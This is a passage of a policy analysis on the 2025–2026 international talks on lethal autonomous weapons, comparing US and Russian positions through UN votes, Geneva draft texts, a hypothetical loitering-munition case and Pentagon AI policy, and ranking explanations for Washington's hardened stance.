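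The precision argument compares autonomous weapons with the alternatives, so one attack does not refute it. A munition that homes in on one radar may well kill fewer civilians than shelling the hill where the radar stands. Before launching it, an officer can also make the qualitative judgment that Schwarz and Dorsey require, so their objection does not rule out every autonomous weapon.

But the argument supports much less than Russia wants it to. It is a reason against banning precise weapons or requiring a person to approve each strike, but not against requiring states to test autonomous weapons, keep records or limit where they operate. A state whose weapons are as accurate as it believes should find those requirements fairly easy to meet.

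### One munition under four sets of requirements

A hypothetical case illustrates what the more specific rules would change. An officer wants to send a loitering munition to search a square 20 kilometres on each side for enemy radars. It will search for up to two hours without a communications link, attack the first radar that matches its target profile, and disable itself if it finds none. The square contains three enemy air-defence radars and a civilian airport with its own radar.

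The officer has the same ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution under all four approaches in the table. The column for the Chair's draft combines the measures listed in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) with the fuller wording of the December text and the ICRC's description of the summer draft. The column for the adopted text relies on delegates' descriptions.

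| | Chair's draft | Adopted text | Directive 3000.09 | Russian position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it treat the munition as an autonomous weapon? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because it is a munition |
| Review before use | Legal review, with another after significant changes | Legal review, as far as each state is already obliged | Legal review and two senior reviews, repeated after substantial changes | Legal review under Article 36 |
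| Limits set before launch | Types of target, area, duration and number of attacks | Probably similar limits | Area and duration consistent with the commander's intentions | Similar limits are possible, but the state chooses |
| Technical standard | Predictable, reliable and traceable | Use and effects "can be understood" | Functions as anticipated in realistic tests | Testing is one possible form of control |
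| May it change its own mission in flight? | Not significantly, without human intervention | Unclear | Only within the commander's intentions | No specific rule |
| Must someone be able to stop it in flight? | No, if it can disable itself | Apparently not | No, but it must break off if it cannot finish within its limits | No specific rule for munitions |

All four approaches would allow the launch if the officer had done the preparatory work. Even the Chair's draft did not require a communications link, because it allowed a weapon to disable itself instead of having a person deactivate it in time. The ICRC's restriction would allow the attack on the air-defence radars because they are military by nature. The fear that specific rules would ban useful weapons is therefore exaggerated in this case.

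The requirements differ more before launch. The Pentagon's procedure is the most demanding because it requires two senior reviews. Suppose engineers update the software that distinguishes one radar from another after those reviews. A faulty update could make the weapon identify the airport's radar as an enemy one. The Chair's draft and the directive would both require a further review if the change was large enough. The adopted text apparently would not, and the Russian papers do not address such updates.

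It is unclear whether the adopted text limits changes to a weapon's mission. On Friday evening Türkiye mentioned a paragraph about autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorized. The following week France said the text lacked limits on a weapon's power to change its mission parameters. Delegates may have deleted or weakened the paragraph in between. The text is clearer about who exercises control. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece accepted the phrase "control and human judgment" because the draft specified that humans exercise the control. France described the adopted text in the same way. Italy added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, which seems to include limits that the officer sets beforehand.

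Now suppose a line of cars carrying civilians stops beside one of the air-defence radars ninety minutes into the flight. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. Without a link, the officer may never find this out, and the munition kills the civilians. If the officer's original judgment was reasonable, nobody has necessarily broken the law. None of the four approaches would have required a way to recall the munition.

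The officer could have reduced the danger by setting tighter limits. A search of 400 square kilometres for two hours covers 800 square-kilometre hours, a crude measure of how much civilian life the munition might encounter. Halving each side of the square and the flight time cuts the figure to 100, an eighth of the original, though the munition may then miss its target radar. IHL requires feasible precautions but does not specify an area or duration. The Chair's draft named the limits to consider but set no numbers, so it also left the choice to the officer. However, the draft would have made that choice harder to overlook and easier for an investigator to ask about afterwards.

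Existing law therefore applies to the munition from launch to strike, as both governments maintain. More specific rules might still lead officers to comply with that law more often. To find out, states would need evidence from tests, exercises and past attacks on whether measures such as time limits, records and repeated reviews prevent mistakes, and how much they hinder military operations. The American proposal that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply IHL to these weapons could produce some of that evidence. That evidence might also support rules that the governments sharing it had opposed.

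## When did Washington move towards Moscow's position?

Washington hardly had to move on a treaty, because the United States and Russia both opposed negotiating one in 2018 and neither has supported one since. But the American vote at the United Nations changed from yes in December 2024 to no in November 2025. The American position on specific wording in the Geneva draft seems to have hardened in early 2026.

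### Opposing a treaty, 2018 to 2021

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the GGE start negotiating a legally binding instrument. Campaigners who followed the session named Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as opponents of the proposal. Washington therefore already shared Moscow's opposition to negotiating a treaty, as did three American partners.

Washington and Moscow had different reasons. Washington was defending a flexible standard for autonomous weapons it expected armies to use, while Moscow held that no such weapons were yet in operation.

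In 2019 the CCW parties, including both governments, adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should also assess and reduce risks when they design, develop, test and deploy such weapons. The paragraph on design and development that both governments opposed in 2026 went further and would have asked designers to take all the elements into account.

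The principles also describe the CCW as an appropriate framework for dealing with these weapons. In 2024, Russia was still citing the principles, along with the outcome of the 2021 Review Conference, as a reason to keep the talks in Geneva.

In December 2021, shortly before that conference, the American delegation rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Russia had also opposed a treaty that year, but it argued that existing law needed no adapting, which would make a code largely unnecessary too. The conference extended the talks without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

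The United States then put considerable work into non-binding texts, which suggests that it wanted some kind of international text. In February 2023 it presented its Political Declaration on military AI. The following month it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons to the GGE, with prohibitions and other measures based on IHL.

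### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. Neither body needs consensus and the resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote no without blocking anything, which makes the votes a fairly good guide to what governments think.

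| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 (resolution 78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 (resolution 79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
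| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 (resolution 80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The last total comes from Stop Killer Robots' announcement, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It does not show how the United States or Russia voted, so 2025 is the latest year for which their votes can be compared.

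Small changes in the totals mean little, because some delegations miss votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the total of yes votes in 2024 rose by five between the committee and the Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted yes the second time. The American switch in 2025 also had almost no effect on the result.

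Russia voted against the resolution every year from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 its delegate announced that Russia would also vote against four individual paragraphs, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. In 2024 it opposed ten. The texts differed, so the higher number is not evidence that Russia's position had hardened.

The United States changed its vote at some point in the eleven months after 2 December 2024, a period that includes the change of administration in January 2025. There was little sign of the change in May, when the General Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists an American delegate among the first day's speakers.

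In September 2025, neither government joined the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft. Two months before the vote changed, Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, predicted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025) that Russia, the United States or others might well veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

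### Eleven paragraphs, eleven votes

Any delegation can request a separate vote on part of a resolution. The United States, Iran and Russia did so for the 2025 text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and the committee voted on eleven paragraphs before voting on the whole text. The table combines the votes in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) with the wording of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

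| Subject of the paragraph | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the 2023 and 2024 resolutions | For | Against |
| Affirms that international law applies, including IHL and human rights law | For | Abstained |
| Notes serious concerns, including ethical ones | For | Abstained |
| Warns of an arms race, escalation and proliferation | For | Abstained |
| Supports addressing military AI multilaterally | For | Against |
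| Recognizes contributions from UN bodies, the ICRC, civil society and others | For | Abstained |
| Notes the Secretary-General's calls to negotiate a treaty | Against | Against |
| Appreciates the 2025 consultations in New York | Against | Abstained |
| Calls for a comprehensive approach that considers law, technology, ethics and security | For | Abstained |
| Asks CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | Against | Against |
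| Puts the subject on the Assembly's next agenda | Against | Against |

The two governments cast the same vote on only three of the eleven paragraphs, and Russia did not vote for any of the eleven. The United States voted for every paragraph that described the weapons' dangers or the law that applies to them. It voted against four paragraphs, which concerned whether states should negotiate and whether the General Assembly should keep discussing the subject.

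The United States went further than Russia in one case, casting the only vote against the paragraph on the New York consultations. Its own delegate had spoken at those consultations in May. Russia abstained, even though it had argued in 2024 that they would add nothing to the work in Geneva.

India's vote suggests that the United States could have opposed a treaty without rejecting the resolution. Like the United States, India prefers guidelines to a treaty, and it voted against the first resolution in 2023. By 2025 the United States had moved away from the majority, but India voted for the text as a whole, abstaining on the paragraph about future negotiations. Explaining its vote, India (2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns.

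### What explanation did Washington give?

According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States was among the countries that explained their votes on the autonomous weapons text. Its votes on individual paragraphs suggest that it objected to a treaty, which it had opposed for years, and to holding the discussion in New York as well as Geneva. In a statement to the First Committee that autumn, the United States called the GGE "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS" and praised its "significant progress" in 2025.

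The delegation's more general remarks fit the second objection. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the nuclear texts said the country's votes that session reflected, among other things, the administration's wish to make the UN "more efficient and fit for purpose". A government with that aim might well oppose a second set of talks on the same weapons. But efficiency cannot explain why Washington voted against finishing the elements in Geneva, its preferred forum. It more likely objected to the words "with a view to future negotiations".

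The resolution is also not among the texts that the United States criticized that year over references to gender or the UN's development goals. The US *Explanation of vote* on regional disarmament lists 16 such texts, from several parts of the committee's agenda.

#### The resolutions on military AI

Washington gave a more specific reason for changing its vote on a different resolution, which covers military AI as a whole. It had voted for a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in 2025 the American delegation warned of an "unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" that would centralize control over a critical technology.

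The United States voted against a mild text that arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss opportunities, challenges and possible next steps. The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it.

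The explanation suggests that Washington had begun to object to international discussion of military AI because of where it might lead. The same worry may well have influenced its vote on autonomous weapons, since both changes came in the same session. But the American delegation had voted for a paragraph in the autonomous weapons text that supported addressing military AI multilaterally, so it did not object to all discussion between governments.

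The United States and Russia also voted against a new resolution on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, which the Assembly adopted by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. That vote is weaker evidence about the relationship between Washington and Moscow, because Britain and France also opposed the text.

The United States and Russia still voted differently on some other disarmament issues. In the same committee, the United States cast the only vote against each of two resolutions, one on the nuclear test ban treaty and one on the report of the UN Disarmament Commission. Russia voted for both, according to the United Nations record.

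### Declarations on responsible military AI

Since 2023 a group of governments has also held summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. Each has produced a non-binding declaration that states can endorse.

| Summit | Declaration | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
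| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Dutch hosts left Russia out of the first summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, so its absence from the list of endorsers does not show what it thought of the text. The American change is easier to interpret. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Much of this resembled Washington's own Political Declaration from three years earlier.

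Nobody was proposing a treaty at A Coruña, so opposition to one cannot explain the US refusal to endorse the declaration there. By February 2026 the United States was evidently unwilling to endorse at least some non-binding texts of a kind it had recently supported. The refusal does not show which wording, if any, it objected to, since it may simply not have wanted to join any more declarations.

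### "Hardened over the past six months"

On 4 September 2026, the last scheduled day of the Geneva talks, a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the past six months. Six months earlier, on 4 March, the GGE was in the middle of the session at which the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control", so the diplomat was probably comparing the two sessions.

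The remark cannot refer to the change in the American vote in New York, which came four months before the March session. It also cannot refer simply to a preference for guidelines over a treaty, though Le Poidevin mentions that preference alongside the shift, because Washington had already proposed a non-binding code in 2021. Over those six months, Washington more likely changed how much it would accept in a non-binding text.

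Some evidence suggests that Washington moved towards Moscow's position after the autumn of 2025. That autumn, the United States praised the GGE's progress on a draft that called for human control as well as judgment. It resisted that wording in March 2026, and by September it wanted changes to many other paragraphs too.

The change was more gradual than this sequence makes it look. The United States had preferred "judgment" for years, and a government can praise a group's progress without accepting every phrase in its draft. Washington and Moscow had also agreed on some wording before 2026, such as keeping "lethal" in the definition, though they agreed on more by September.

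The United States and Russia still held the same position on a treaty in November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the Review Conference's weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that it was still undecided whether future measures would be binding.

In November 2025, the United States voted for a paragraph applying human rights law to autonomous weapons and two paragraphs that mentioned ethics. Ten months later, Human Rights Watch named it among the states behind the removal of ethical considerations and of international law beyond IHL. This may not be a reversal, because a general remark in a resolution commits a government to much less than an instruction to its commanders does. Canada also voted for all three paragraphs and later openly objected to the ethics clause in Geneva.

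## What hardened Washington's position?

No American official appears to have publicly explained why the United States wanted more changes to the Geneva draft in 2026 than in 2025. The senior diplomat who told Le Poidevin that the position had hardened did not say why, and the American mission did not immediately answer her questions. Campaigners and analysts have suggested that Washington wanted military advantage, had come to rely on AI in the war with Iran, resented limits set by AI companies, opposed international control of AI, or feared falling behind China.

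All these suggestions are based on real documents or events, but some of the events happened too late to explain why the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The United States votes against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI; the White House dates its new National Security Strategy |
| 9 January 2026 | The Pentagon issues its AI strategy |
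| February 2026 | The United States does not endorse the A Coruña declaration; the Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk; the war with Iran begins |
| 2–6 March 2026 | In Geneva, the American delegation refuses "human control" |
| 29 April 2026 | The defense secretary tells Congress about a planned command for autonomous warfare |
| 5 June 2026 | President Trump orders an update of Directive 3000.09 |
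| 31 August–4 September 2026 | In Geneva, the American delegation seeks changes to many paragraphs |
| 30 September 2026 | The defense secretary announces the Autonomous Warfare Command |
| 4 November 2026 | The United States submits a working paper against a treaty |

### Military advantage

The simplest explanation may be that the Pentagon is rushing to build autonomous weapons and does not want an international text to slow it down. Hiebert writes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an essay for a Canadian think tank, that the 2025 National Security Strategy commits the United States to dominance in such weapons.

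The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) mentions autonomous systems once, in a list of technologies that deserve research money. The White House wants the world's most "lethal, and technologically advanced military". It also concludes from recent wars that the United States needs large numbers of cheap weapons, because stopping a low-cost drone can cost far more than building one. But a government could want all of that and still accept a clause on reliability. The strategy does not mention the Geneva talks, and it is dated the same month as the two votes in New York, so at most it records the thinking behind them.

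The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, is better evidence. The department issued it on 9 January, seven weeks before the March session. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to treat military AI as a race that the fastest side wins. He told them that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy may lose funding.

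Hegseth also listed obstacles he wanted removed, including testing and certification policies that slow fielding. He put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of a new monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Under Directive 3000.09, the same under secretary is one of three officials who must approve most autonomous weapons before development, so one person must both review these weapons and remove whatever delays them. The board might be able to waive parts of the directive, since most of it is not statutory. However, Hegseth's memo does not mention the directive, and there is no public sign that the board has waived any of it.

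He was blunter in remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying that barriers in testing and evaluation were now "operational risks" and that the department was "blowing up these barriers".

This matters in Geneva because a clause asking for predictable and reliable weapons in practice requires testing. Engineers can call the radar-hunting munition reliable only after many trials, some of them against an opponent who jams or imitates the radar. A department that regards slow testing as a danger has an obvious reason to dislike the clause. On 2 September, however, the American delegate proposed that states test the reliability of their weapons, which is odd for a government that wants testing out of the text. The delegate did not ask for the whole clause to be removed until the next day.

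Later, on 29 April, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*. A sub-unified command sits inside an existing command. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the approximately $226 million it had previously received.

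On 30 September, less than four weeks after the Geneva session, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Congress has to authorize a new combatant command, but the officials in charge of the project wrote that if legislation does not come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

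The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and on a large scale. Many unmanned systems are remotely piloted, and the Geneva draft would not have stopped the Pentagon from buying those. The command may still want many of its drones to find and attack targets by themselves, since one pilot per drone becomes expensive when there are thousands.

The budget request and the April announcement came between the two Geneva sessions, so they could have influenced the delegation in September. They can explain the March refusal only if officials were already planning along these lines, which is likely but undocumented. Neither the National Security Strategy nor the January memo mentions the Geneva talks, and published accounts of the new command do not link it to the talks.

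One possible reason the Pentagon cared about a nonbinding text is domestic politics. Senators were trying to write stricter rules on autonomous weapons into law that summer, and they could have cited an international text that had American support. This is speculation, but it would explain why the delegation fought over the word "should".

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The war with Iran began at the end of February 2026, days before the GGE met. In the first 24 hours, American forces found close to 1,000 targets with the help of a chatbot made by Anthropic, according to the Washington Post's account as relayed by IANS.

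In this case, the chatbot Claude helped identify targets and was not an autonomous weapon. It worked inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military decision-making platform. Hiebert, citing the Wall Street Journal and Axios, says it was used to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate how a battle might develop. In the published accounts, Claude helped people decide what to attack, and they then carried out the attacks with separate weapons.

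Most of the clauses in dispute in Geneva would therefore not have applied to what the armed forces did in Iran. The exception may be the provision on human review of targets identified by AI, which only the Post reports was deleted. If the provision existed in the form the Post described, it is the one most likely to have troubled Washington, which had just used AI to identify targets.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One officer could not check them properly at that rate, but twenty officers working at once could each spend nearly half an hour per target. A duty to review would have required more staff or a slower campaign, but it would not have made AI-assisted targeting impossible. It is not publicly known how carefully people checked the targets in Iran.

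The Pentagon is expanding this kind of work. One of the seven leading projects in Hegseth's January memo, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced the project's launch in partnership with several regional military commands.

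There are several reasons to doubt that the war hardened Washington's position. It began so soon before the March session that the delegation had little time to change its instructions in response, and the American preference for "judgment" was already years old. On the morning of 2 September, when the other contested clauses came up, the American delegate did not object to a review of AI-identified targets. Varella linked targeting in the war to the refusal of "human control", but no official has done so.

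### Limits set by AI companies

Anthropic does not allow customers to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, according to Varella. The Pentagon wanted a contract without these limits.

This was already policy before the quarrel became public. In the January memo, Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also told the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

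On 27 February, the Friday before the GGE's session opened, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and agreed to a replacement deal with OpenAI. Hiebert explains that the designation barred Anthropic from doing business with the Pentagon's many contractors and suppliers. The Pentagon had six months to remove Anthropic's models from its own systems.

Hiebert wrote that legal experts expected the government's case to fail in court, but that the Pentagon had already moved on and set an alarming precedent. Elon Musk's xAI also began providing its Grok model for military use. Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University quoted in the same essay, warned that rewarding the first company willing to cross ethical lines "starts a race to the bottom".

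OpenAI's reported contract with the Pentagon restricts the use of its models in autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". If the United States joined a treaty requiring human control, the restriction would apply wherever the treaty did. A non-binding text would trigger the restriction only if the Pentagon copied it into its own policy. The US delegation kept the phrase "human control" out of the Geneva draft in March, which would also have kept it out of any treaty based on that draft. There is no evidence that the delegates had the contract in mind, and the Pentagon had agreed to it only days earlier.

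OpenAI's national security chief defended the deal by pointing out that it confines the company's models to the cloud, while an autonomous weapon needs software that runs on board. This should keep the models out of a munition that has lost its radio link, but not out of a targeting platform like Maven, which does not have to be on the weapon, or necessarily out of a drone with a working connection.

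In both the quarrel with Anthropic and the talks in Geneva, Washington was willing to accept the law as a limit on its weapons but resisted anything beyond it, whether a company's terms of use or a paragraph that went further than IHL. Varella and other campaigners argue that an administration that has just punished a supplier for setting limits might well instruct its diplomats to refuse similar ones from foreign governments. Their argument rests on resemblance, and American officials have not made it. The dispute is probably better seen as another result of the January memo than as a separate cause.

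### Opposition to global governance of AI

American officials have come closer to linking this explanation to the talks than they have with any other discussed so far. In November 2025, four months before the March session, the United States voted against the resolution on military AI in a UN committee, and its delegation warned of "centralized control over a critical technology". It had voted for a similar resolution the year before, so the timing of the change fits this explanation.

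Klare connects the statement to Trump's call to win a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and to warnings from technology industry leaders that even mild international controls would threaten their development of advanced AI. The first connection is well supported, since Hegseth opened his January memo by quoting Trump's executive order on AI dominance. The second is harder to establish, because the government and the industry could have reached the same opinion independently.

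The National Security Strategy expresses the same attitude more generally. The White House opposes "sovereignty-sapping incursions" by the most intrusive transnational organizations and wants to reform such bodies so that they further American interests. It still wants American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward", and Hegseth's memo cites a plan to lead in international AI diplomacy. Washington seems to object to rules that other governments write or that an international body could enforce, rather than to international diplomacy itself.

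This would explain why the United States refused even the non-binding A Coruña declaration in February. It would also explain the votes against continuing the discussion of autonomous weapons in New York, where the majority decides.

Hostility to international governance in general is a weaker explanation for the detailed bargaining in September. If the United States had simply wanted no governance, it could have blocked the Geneva text. Instead, its delegation offered new wording for paragraph after paragraph, lobbied other governments and joined the consensus. The reason may be the CCW's consensus rule, which prevents other states from imposing a regime on Washington. Taking part therefore carries little risk, and a text with American edits is safer than one that others finish elsewhere. But general hostility to governance does not explain why the United States rejected the word "explainable"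 and accepted "can be understood".

### Competition with China

The argument about China runs roughly as follows. China is developing autonomous weapons and would not respect limits on them. A war in the western Pacific would involve long distances and heavy jamming, so weapons that do not need a radio link would be especially useful. If the United States restricts its own autonomous weapons, it may therefore lose such a war.

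There is good evidence for some of this. Hiebert reports that researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022 and found that the armed forces were developing AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The White House's strategy mentions autonomous systems once, in its chapter on Asia, where it lists them among technologies that "will decide the future of military power". The same chapter makes deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, ideally by keeping a clear military advantage.

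There is little direct evidence that competition with rivals such as China shaped the US position in the UN talks. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the United States declined to support a resolution because it needed to keep its technological lead over competitors such as China and Russia. This is a paraphrase, and in the official explanation of the military AI vote, which Klare quotes, the United States instead objected to centralized control. Hegseth's January memo repeatedly refers to a race but never mentions China.

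The American working paper of 4 November comes closer to an official explanation. In it, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), Washington argued that non-binding rules would avoid separate legal regimes that apply only to the countries that ratify a treaty. A government worried about China could make this argument, since a treaty that Washington joined and Beijing did not would restrict only the United States. But it also applies to Russia or any other state that stayed out, and Edwards does not report that the paper mentions China.

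The timing and China's conduct in Geneva also weaken the argument. The Biden administration faced the same rival, yet it voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and promoted its own political declaration. In Geneva, China supported several of the changes the United States wanted, including replacing "must" with "should", and joined the consensus on the result. If American officials feared that China would ignore the rules, they had good reason to doubt a treaty, because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous and inspectors might never notice. But they had much less reason to weaken a voluntary text, because China could ignore a weak version as easily as a strong one.

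### The delegation's own explanation

In Geneva the American delegation objected on legal grounds, saying that some paragraphs misstated IHL or presented good practice as law, and that existing law already applies. In the November working paper, Washington also argued that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology and military practice change, and it proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. It said no one had shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions, and argued that autonomy, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians.

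This explanation is an old one, but it is the only one that American officials have openly tied to the Geneva talks, and it matches much of what their delegate did there. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument. The department feared, according to the article, that a treaty would hold back legitimate and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States conceded that disagreement about which weapons were under discussion had led states to take different approaches, although it had long considered a working definition unnecessary. At that point it seemed to be becoming more accommodating.

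Washington had made the same argument for years, so the argument alone cannot explain why its position hardened in 2026. The law of armed conflict did not change that winter, but the text moved closer to adoption. Lawyers can tolerate loose wording in a draft that will be revised many more times, but they have to object before the final version. In the week of the March session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to more than 70, according to Varella. A paragraph that had looked like a talking point in 2025 now looked more like the first draft of a treaty, so even a delegation whose views had not changed would have had good reason to press them harder.

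Two facts suggest that legal accuracy was not Washington's only reason. It does not explain why the United States wanted to delete the clause on predictable and reliable weapons, which already used "should". It is also a poor reason for refusing the declaration at A Coruña, which did not claim to be law.

The working paper does not clearly separate the legal argument from the military one. In it, Washington warned that to "hamper responsible innovation" would defeat the convention's humanitarian purpose. That is the nearest an official comes to connecting the Geneva talks with the Pentagon's wish to develop these weapons quickly. However, the paper appeared two months after the September session and presents innovation as a benefit to civilians, without mentioning military advantage.

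### Ranking the explanations

The explanations below appear in order of how well they account for the change in 2026. If the question were why Washington opposes a treaty at all, its own legal argument would come first.

1. Opposition to global governance of AI has the best support. Officials stated it at the UN before the March session, and it fits the change in votes and the refusal at A Coruña.
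2. Legal accuracy and flexibility, made more urgent by the approaching deadline, fit the recorded edits best, but not the wider change outside Geneva.
3. Military advantage has strong documents behind it, above all the January memo, and the dates are right. The connection to Geneva is an inference.
4. Resistance to limits set by AI companies follows the same principle as the American position in Geneva, but only outsiders have linked the two.
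5. Competition with China is real and long-standing, which makes it a weak explanation for a change within a few months.
6. Reliance on AI targeting in Iran comes last, because the war began too late and involved a different use of AI.

The first three explanations can easily be true together. An administration that distrusts international rules and wants to field weapons quickly will tell its lawyers to read a draft strictly, and the lawyers' objections may still be correct. Separating the explanations would require knowing what Washington told other governments in private. It formally approached at least six of them in September and presumably gave reasons. If it objected to misstatements of IHL and offered replacement wording, the delegation's own account would be much better supported. If it asked for whole clauses to be deleted, including clauses that no lawyer could mistake for law,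 the wish for freedom of action would be the better explanation. The closed session's successive drafts, with each delegation's proposals marked, would provide a similar test.

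## Why has Moscow resisted new rules throughout?

Russia opposed a ban on autonomous weapons years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the war alone cannot explain its resistance. *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* (The Moscow Times, August 2018) relayed a story from the business daily Kommersant, in which Foreign Ministry sources confirmed this opposition shortly before a session in Geneva. Russia was already interested in using these weapons against terrorists and to limit casualties. In 2014, a deputy prime minister had announced that Russia was developing combat robots that could act independently.

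Russian diplomats have repeatedly argued that existing law is sufficient, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that autonomous weapons may spare civilians. They also insist on holding the talks in the CCW. Analysts have suggested other reasons for Russia's resistance, such as the war in Ukraine, distrust of the West and a wish to protect its status as a great power. Russian statements support distrust of the West as a reason to some extent, but the other two are almost entirely inferences.

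### Keeping the talks in the CCW

In a statement on 6 November 2024 explaining its vote against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, Russia accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the GGE by starting parallel talks in New York "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity". It called the CCW the "only optimal" place for the discussion because the GGE includes all the key states that research and use the technology, and it balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. Russia added that states outside the CCW can attend the GGE anyway. It also rejected "artificial deadlines", which would include the Secretary-General's proposed 2026 deadline for a treaty.

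Russia can block a decision in the CCW but not in the General Assembly, where the majority wins. It lost every Assembly vote on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025 by a wide margin. If the talks moved to New York, other governments would no longer need Russia's consent.

A UN General Assembly resolution would not bind Russia, but the Assembly can convene a conference to write a treaty. It convened one on nuclear weapons, which adopted a ban by majority vote in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and Russia could stay out of one on autonomous weapons too. Russia might still find such weapons harder to export or justify publicly if most countries outlawed them.

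Russia has a fair point about the key states, since rules that the main producers reject may change little on the battlefield. Its point about inclusiveness is weaker, because a state outside the CCW can speak in the GGE but cannot take part in its decisions. Russia's warning that talks in New York would undermine the GGE also looks mistaken so far. The Assembly held its informal consultations in May 2025, and the GGE still agreed on a text sixteen months later.

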